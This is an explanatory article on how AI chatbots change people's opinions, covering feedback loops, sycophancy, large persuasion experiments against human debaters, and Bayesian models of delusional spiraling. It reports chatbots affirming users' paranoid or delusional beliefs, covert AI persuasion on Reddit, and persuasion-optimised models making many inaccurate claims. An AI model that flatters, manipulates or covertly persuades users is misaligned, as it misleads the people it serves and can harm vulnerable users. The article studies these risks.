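# AI persuasion and human opinion: feedback loops, and how AI influence differs from other social influence

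## What is a feedback loop between an AI and a person's opinions?

A feedback loop forms when an AI's output changes a person's views and the changed views in turn change the AI's later output. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, and many people use chatbots for emotional support and personal advice as well as for work. Some of what they believe afterwards comes from those conversations. Users also influence chatbots, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and its developers adjust it to what users like.

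*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both. In one example, the user writes that his team did not invite him to lunch, asks whether they are trying to exclude him, and adds that he may be overthinking it. The chatbot affirms the worry, the user replies with more certainty, and the chatbot then responds to that more certain message. The researchers told the chatbot which of six attitudes to adopt, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in either side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next one. This shows that the messages can escalate, but not that a real person's beliefs would escalate with them, because the users were simulated.

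*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports a real case of this kind. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, believed that a printer at home was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him, and ChatGPT affirmed both beliefs. According to the police, he killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI, whose statement did not address the merits of the claims. The suit itself describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered the version of ChatGPT at issue.

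A feedback loop needs influence in both directions. If Soelberg's suspicions would have grown just as fast without the chatbot, then the chatbot only reflected them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, noting that radio and television shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Loops could also form outside psychiatry, around opinions about a colleague, a diet or a tax. In the mathematical model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion.

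### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any effect one party has on another's beliefs, attitudes or choices. Persuasion is influence through reasons, evidence or appeals that the other person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, so this is a working one.

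None of these definitions requires the AI to intend anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists more mundane reasons a model might write persuasively: it learned from text full of persuasion, its developers rewarded it for changing minds, or it was instructed to persuade.

Jones and Bergen count manipulation as a kind of persuasion, as does much of the experimental literature. The reason is practical: a human or machine trying to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair argument, and selective use of true facts falls somewhere between the two. A "persuasion effect" measured in an experiment may therefore include some manipulation.

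Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the chat logs from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a chatbot describes a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Sycophancy is well suited to a feedback loop because it can strengthen an opinion the user already holds without introducing a new one.

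Persuasion is overt when the user can tell that the AI is arguing for something, and covert when the aim stays hidden. For example, a chatbot is overt if it says it will argue for a higher fuel tax. University of Zurich researchers used covert persuasion when they ran AI agents in a Reddit debating forum without authorisation. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics used in that experiment. Readers could see the arguments but could not tell that an AI was making them. An "AI" label solves only part of this problem, because the user still does not know what the AI's operator wants them to believe.

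### How a chatbot learns

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly.

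Post-training turns a model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, this technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the scores cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the answer. After post-training, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains an update.

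### Three routes back to the AI

A person's changed opinion can affect the AI's later output without changing the model's weights. At every turn, the software feeds the model the whole conversation so far, so if the person writes with more confidence, the model's later responses are based partly on that message. Some chatbots also store information about the user and retrieve it in later sessions. This conversation loop involves one person and can repeat many times in an evening. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that stored memory preserves a mistaken assumption as readily as a useful preference. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

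In the training loop, people's reactions to a model shape its next version. When a chatbot confirms a user's suspicion, the user may be pleased and click the thumbs-up button. If the developer trains on such clicks, the next version becomes more likely to confirm the suspicions of everyone who uses it, including people who never rated anything. OpenAI added a training signal based on these clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and it named the signal as one of several likely causes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) identify the underlying mistake, which is that developers treat people's preferences as an independent source of truth although the model has already helped to shape them. Using professional raters doesn't guarantee independence,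 because they may use AI models themselves, as *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes, and some have a model do the rating for them.

Another feedback loop runs through public text. People publish text that an AI wrote or edited, other people read it and adjust their views, and later AI systems train on the resulting web text. This loop can reach people who have never used a chatbot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models only one link of it. In that model, an AI slightly changes the opinion in a person's post while polishing it, and everyone else in the network reacts to the polished version.

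The web already contains a lot of AI text that could feed the public-text loop. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than five million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. It estimates that about 24% of pages open to web crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. But the estimate counts every page equally, so an AI-edited price list counts as much as a political essay. AI text is also most common on the sites that the rest of the web links to least (27.5% of pages, against 11.6% on the most central sites), so it probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of all pages. These figures don't show how far AI text shifts anyone's opinions.

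Different kinds of feedback loop can coexist in one application and drive each other, a general point made in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Soelberg, for instance, posted hours of video of his chatbot conversations on YouTube, which made a private exchange public.

### Gain

How far a loop moves someone depends on how much of each shift survives the trip round. Gain is the share of one round's shift that comes back as further shift in the next. If the gain stays constant, the shifts add up like this:

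total shift = first shift + (first shift × gain) + (first shift × gain²) + … = first shift / (1 − gain)

In an invented example, a first conversation moves someone 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. With a gain of 0.5, the next rounds add 1 point, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the total approaches 4. With a gain of 0.9, they add 1.8, then 1.62, and so on, and the total slowly approaches 20. With a gain of 1, every round adds another 2 points, and the total grows until something outside the loop stops it, such as the end of the scale. With a gain above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

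An experiment that stopped after the first conversation would record 2 points in each of these cases. The closer the gain is to 1, the more a small error in estimating it changes the predicted total. Increasing the gain from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, doubles the total from 20 points to 40.

Real loops will be messier than the formula. Gain need not stay constant, since a person who is already certain has little room to become more so, and friends and events also affect opinions. Gain also depends on what counts as a round, which might be one message, one session or one generation of a model, so a gain per message can't be compared with a gain per model release. The threshold does carry over. Qiu and colleagues find one in a model where many users and one AI learn from each other's beliefs. They multiply the users' trust in the AI, the AI's trust in each user and the number of users. Beliefs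 settle on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and on something false if it is above 1.

Mehta and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of time. The influence of each delusional message fades. These influences add up if the next message arrives before the last one's influence has faded, but the loop weakens if they fade faster than new messages arrive.

A loop can also damp a belief when the AI pushes back, which amounts to a negative gain. At a gain of −0.5 (another invented figure), an initial shift of 2 points leads to a correction of 1 point, the weakened belief then leads to a smaller correction, and the total settles at about 1.3 points, less than the first shift alone. There is some evidence that pushing back can change people's opinions. Jones and Bergen cite experiments by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.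 In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced one. However, that study had only 83 participants, and the disagreeing chatbot did not differ significantly from one that reinforced people's views. Damping is also not good in itself, because a chatbot that always disagrees will argue people out of true beliefs as well as false ones.

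### Measuring a change of opinion

Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with an AI. The difference between the two answers is called a point shift. A point shift alone can be misleading, because people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as having had a few minutes to think.

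*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they would not have otherwise. Researchers can't observe how someone who talked to a chatbot would have answered without that conversation, so they use a control group, which answers the same questions without the persuasive chat. If the chatbot group moves from 50 to 58 and the control group from 50 to 51 (invented numbers), the estimated effect is 7 points.

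Comparing groups works only if they were alike to begin with. People who choose to spend hours with a chatbot may be lonelier or more worried than those who do not, and Li and colleagues point out that growing isolation could be a cause of heavy use, an effect of it, or both. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who goes into which group. Researchers can then check that the groups are similar. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the four groups held similar opinions beforehand. The control group's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.94, where the maximum is 1, so people largely kept their places relative to one another. The correlation would not show whether the whole group had shifted in one direction, so researchers still have to compare the groups to measure the effect.

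The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group experiences. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to the same persuasive chatbot, and the researchers varied only what they disclosed about it. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of disclosure, not the effect of talking to the chatbot.

Many studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. This allows comparison between studies with different scales. An effect can be large in SD because the message was powerful or because people's answers were already close together. A shift of 7 points is 0.28 SD on a question where the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.7 SD where it is 10.

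These methods measure the first shift well, but estimating the loop's gain takes repeated rounds in which the AI responds to the person's changed views. Researchers can't run such an experiment on the most serious cases, because no ethics board would let them expose a random half of their volunteers to delusional messages. Mehta and colleagues instead used donated chat logs to test whether the chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the person's next ones, beyond what the person's own earlier messages predicted. Statisticians call this Granger causality. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because something outside the logs, such as a run of sleepless nights, could be influencing both the person's messages and the chatbot's.

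## How strongly does one AI conversation change opinions, compared with people, media and advertising?

In the largest experiments so far, a single conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade moved people's opinions on a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Human persuaders using the same kind of text chat changed opinions less, even when they were experts. But most of the chatbot's effect fades within months, and a campaign can show an advert to far more people than it can get to join a ten-minute chat.

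### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

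Accounts of this study differ on its size. The preprint reports 76,977 participants across three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, also gives nearly 77,000, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives more than 42,000. Even 42,000 is very large for an experiment on persuasion.

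The average shift was 9.4 points. To find out how much of this came from the back-and-forth, the researchers had some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation shifted opinions 2.9 points more than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with its larger GPT-4.5 (52% more). Those figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on conversation.

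*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one on controversial US issues. A difference of 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller study, so the two results may not conflict.

Both studies found little benefit from tailoring the argument to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's initial view and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This counts against a common fear that AI will persuade people by finding each person's weak spot. However, the models in these experiments had only the information collected in a short survey. The result may not apply to a chatbot with months of stored conversations, which would have much more information about its user.

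Model size mattered more. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same basic training for conversation, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. Among commercial models they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness, probably because each company trains its models differently after the first stage. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that a model with 100 times the computing power of the current largest ones would gain only 3.2 points, slightly less than GPT-4o gained between those two versions.

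Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They first trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this gave no significant gain. They had more success training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's view. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the open models. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

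The researchers also varied the style of argument. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing from the other person's values) and deep canvassing (asking about the other person's experiences and listening without judging) were both less persuasive than that simple instruction.

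These results suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

The conditions with the most claims also tended to have the least accurate claims. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it produced more false claims and was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts uses weaker ones along with the good ones.

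From all these results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much a chatbot with the best combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions. Their estimate was 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions the chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

### Voters and candidates

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election, with chatbots that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The US experiment had 2,306 participants (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*), and similar experiments had about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland (Scientific American). Each US participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that knew their political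 preferences and had instructions to stay respectful and factual.

Vargiu and Nai report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved less because they had less room to move.

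The effects were much larger elsewhere, at around 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They also reached double figures in a smaller test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A plausible reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before the experiment, whereas few people have a settled view on whether psychedelics should be legal. An average across all topics would hide this difference.

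Lin and colleagues also found that factual arguments worked best and that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, in every country and with every model they tested. Participants changed their views even though the persuasion was overt, as Nature Asia notes, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

### AI against human persuaders

Earlier research found AI and people about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang (2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Because the analysis dates from 2023, it covers older and weaker systems.

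*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments, which ended in May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

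All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions and averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

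| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Its lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, where AI did slightly better than in the pooled results. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a coached debater, shifted opinions by 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

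The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

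The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version and tied with the coached debaters. So in this setting, the AI appears to have led because it could say much more in the time, not because it had better arguments or a better sense of people.

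Speed and length most likely matter because they allow the AI to make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower on argument strength and on how much they had learned, with smaller drops for enjoyment and feeling understood.

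The restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The number of claims can't explain everything, because the reported increase after coaching implies that debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Human persuaders may get more out of each claim, or something else may have made up the difference. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim.

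Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). This is worrying because persuasion is meant to leave people able to inspect and reject what they hear, and few can check 37 factual claims in 14 minutes.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. The canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. This shows that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, although giving away part of an unexpected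 pound is very different from setting up a monthly donation or changing a vote.

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations (10 for the typical participant), the researchers contacted participants again. In the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also received a new £1 and a new choice about donating, and AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable.

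The 1.9-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance. Still, it fits reasonably well with the earlier results. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so the fading probably slows down. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and issues.

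### How other influences compare

Vargiu and Nai, citing work by Kalla and Broockman, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) came to a similar conclusion from 59 randomised experiments, in which adverts had small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. The table shows why comparing these results with the chatbots' 10 points doesn't justify concluding that a conversation is ten times as strong as an advert.

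| Influence | Outcome | Effect | When measured | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 9.4 points | Immediately; around 40% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month | Paid online survey, UK |
| Short AI-written message (same study) | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | About 7 points | Immediately | Paid online survey, UK |
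| AI conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | About 13 points | Immediately; 1.9 points left after 5–10 months | Paid online survey, UK |
| Human text conversation (same study) | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 4.7 to 9.7 points | Immediately; no detectable effect after 5–10 months | Paid online survey, UK |
| AI conversation (Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai) | Support for a candidate, 0–100 | 2–3 points | Immediately; about a third left after a month | Online experiment before the 2024 US election |
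| Political advertising (Vargiu and Nai) | Vote choice | Under 1 percentage point | Varies by study | Election campaigns |

The first two rows are directly comparable because participants were randomly assigned to have a conversation or read a message, and everything else was the same. The rows for AI and human persuaders in the 2026 study are also directly comparable. Comparisons between the two studies are rougher because the later one used newer models and only ten policies.

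Even without a conversation, the short AI-written message moved people by about 7 points, many times the effect of an advert. Much of the apparent gap between AI conversations and adverts must therefore come from the questions and the setting. A participant in a paid survey reads the whole message and immediately answers a question about it. The message is often the first argument they have heard on the subject. A voter sees an advert between other things and decides weeks later, after hearing many arguments from both sides.

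The experiment on Harris and Trump is the fairest comparison with advertising, because it also concerned candidates in a real election. Its effect of 2 to 3 points is still larger than the typical effect of adverts, but the two effects are in different units. If advertising changes vote choice by 1 percentage point, 1 in 100 people switches sides. A rise of 3 points in average support could come from many people feeling slightly warmer towards a candidate, even if no one switched.

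Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite field experiments by Broockman and Kalla, including one on prejudice against transgender people, in which doorstep conversations had lasting effects on attitudes. The canvassers who were less persuasive than the AI were working by text, so that result doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than canvassers at the door. Still, listening may matter less than the reputation of deep canvassing suggests, since in another field experiment they cite, adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

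The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to. Existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective, so the AI's lead may shrink or disappear against someone the listener knows and trusts.

The effects of partisan television and group pressure are harder to compare with the shift in agreement after one AI conversation. Regular viewers of a partisan channel have chosen it and may have watched it for years, so we can learn little about its influence from a single programme. Conformity experiments typically count how often people go along with a group's wrong answer, which they may do without believing it.

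### Why a larger effect can matter less

An effect per conversation says nothing about how many people have the conversation. For a whole population, the immediate effect is:

average shift = share of people reached × average shift among those reached

In a hypothetical example, an advert reaches 90% of voters and moves them by 0.5 points, which averages 0.45 points across all voters. A chatbot reaches 2% of voters and moves them by 10 points, which averages 0.2 points. The chatbot has 20 times the effect on each person it reaches but less than half the total effect. It would need to reach 4.5% of voters to match the advert's total effect.

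How long the effect lasts also matters. If an election is ten months away and 14% of the chatbot's effect remains, as in the 2026 follow-up, its contribution to the average drops from 0.2 to about 0.03 points. The advert's effect may fade too, but it is easier for a campaign to show an advert again the night before the vote than to persuade someone to have another long chat.

Simon argues on these grounds that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and he expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree. They note that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid. The people least interested in politics may be the easiest to persuade but also the least likely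 to start such a conversation.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen and colleagues used simulations with real-world figures to estimate the cost of persuading one voter. Including the cost of reaching people, it was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. The saving is limited because, although a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, the campaign still has to pay for people's attention. Chen and colleagues also found traditional methods much easier to scale up. They concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, though the risk would grow as more people used them.

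This argument is much weaker for the chatbots people already use, sometimes to ask about politics, than for a campaign that has to find an audience for its own chatbot, because the companies behind existing chatbots don't have to buy attention. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which conversations with such chatbots shifted people's political views, including one in which the chatbots had no instructions to persuade.

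Hackenburg and colleagues cite press reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, who no longer have to seek out a chatbot. Labels may not protect voters much, since an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

An ordinary chatbot conversation probably changes opinions much less than the conversations in these experiments, because most aren't about politics and most chatbots aren't told to win an argument. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal might otherwise have read a misleading article, in which case the chatbot could leave them better informed. But small effects matter when they reach many people. If half of a population discussed politics with the same chatbot, and a slant in its answers moved each of them by 1 point, the average opinion would move by 0.5 points,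 slightly more than with the advert that reached almost everyone.

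## How can a conversation with a chatbot reinforce a belief?

A chatbot can strengthen a belief just by agreeing with it, if the user takes the agreement as an independent opinion. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague may be taking credit for her work. The model is likely to treat the suspicion as reasonable and perhaps describe how people usually steal credit. This feels like a second opinion to her, so in her next message she complains about "what he's doing to me", as if the matter were settled. After a few exchanges like this she is more certain, although the chatbot has no information about the colleague except what she typed.

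The feedback loop weakens if the chatbot disagrees with the user, or if the user discounts its agreement because she knows that chatbots tend to agree with people. Experiments give fairly good evidence that models tend to agree with users and that agreement makes people more certain. Evidence that the whole loop operates in real life comes mainly from the chat logs of 19 people, nearly all of whom believed that a chatbot had harmed them.

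### Counting agreement as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that a belief is three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 75%.

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true / chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose the woman starts at even odds that the colleague is guilty, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Each reply that agrees with her then doubles her odds, so after five replies they are 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her either way, the replies gave her no new information, and her odds should still be even.

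A real chatbot probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose it agrees automatically 60% of the time and otherwise assesses her story honestly, supporting her two times in three if the colleague is guilty and one time in three if he is innocent. It will then agree with her 87% of the time if he is guilty and 73% of the time if he is innocent. Because agreement is only about 1.18 times as likely if he is guilty, five agreeing replies should raise her confidence in his guilt from 50% to about 70%. A disagreeing reply deserves much more weight and should still halve her odds, because the chatbot never disagrees automatically.

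### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

The mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues, applies this reasoning to a long conversation. In their example, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
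2. The chatbot privately looks at two relevant facts, such as a study that found no link with autism or a child's severe allergic reaction. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her one fact.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy parameter, π, is the chance that a given reply is sycophantic. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it is made up. The chatbot isn't told whether vaccines are safe and isn't designed to convince the user either way. The user knows how reliable such facts are in general, but she assumes that every reply is impartial. Each fact therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%).

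Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). The rate was already detectably higher at a π of 0.1, and it reached one half at a π of 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines and the user's final belief depends on chance early in the conversation. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that estimated π at between 50% and 70% for leading models.

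A short calculation with these settings shows that the spiral starts easily. At a π of 0.6, once the user is more than about 57% confident in the false view, the next reply is more likely to support it than to contradict it. A single misleading fact takes her from 50% to 60%. She can still recover, but the replies now push her toward the false view on average, and the push gets stronger as her confidence grows. When she is 99% confident, about three in four replies support the false view.

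False information alone doesn't explain this. Another simulated chatbot made up facts at random. It also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above zero, because its errors didn't depend on the opinion the user expressed.

### Why true facts and warnings only partly help

In a second version of the simulation, limiting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common, but they still increased with π. A sycophantic reply still picked whichever fact best suited the user's opinion. With two facts to choose from, the chatbot can find at least one that supports the false view 64% of the time, whereas a fact picked at random supports it 40% of the time. The user goes wrong because she treats a selected fact as a random one. At a π of 0.6, replies start to push her the wrong way when she is about 85% confident in the false view, compared with about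 57% in the first version. To reach that point, she has to hear five more misleading facts than accurate ones, instead of one more.

Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. She spiralled much less often than an unwarned user. Her risk was still detectably higher than with an impartial chatbot when π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards. She can detect constant flattery and stops relying on the chatbot. If it flatters her only occasionally, its replies are still useful enough that she keeps relying on them, and she mistakes some of the flattery for information.

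Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. The informed user did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Similarly, in an economic model of a courtroom, a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" needs qualification. The high rates of spiralling come from the user who updates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Probability theory limits the risk for a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic. If she starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Knowing about sycophancy therefore removes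 most of the danger in the model. A 1% risk would still affect many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots, and real people won't correct for flattery as well as she does.

Chandra and colleagues cite press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting long conversations with a chatbot, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was sycophantic, but his delusions kept getting worse.

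The simulation leaves out much of what probably mattered to Torres. Its user has no emotions, never gets tired and considers a single yes-or-no question. She can't stop talking to the chatbot or ask anyone else. The chatbot never deliberately argues against her, and its earlier messages affect its later ones only through her opinion. So the simulation shows that sycophancy can be enough to cause a spiral, but we can't use it to estimate how often people spiral.

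### Losing outside checks

Most people have other sources of information, which slow the loop. Suppose the simulated user hears half of her facts from an impartial source outside the conversation. At a π of 0.6, flattery then makes up only 30% of what she hears, and the evidence starts to push her the wrong way only once she is about 73% confident in the false view, rather than 57%. If the chatbot supplies only a sixth of her facts, the evidence favours the truth on average however confident she is.

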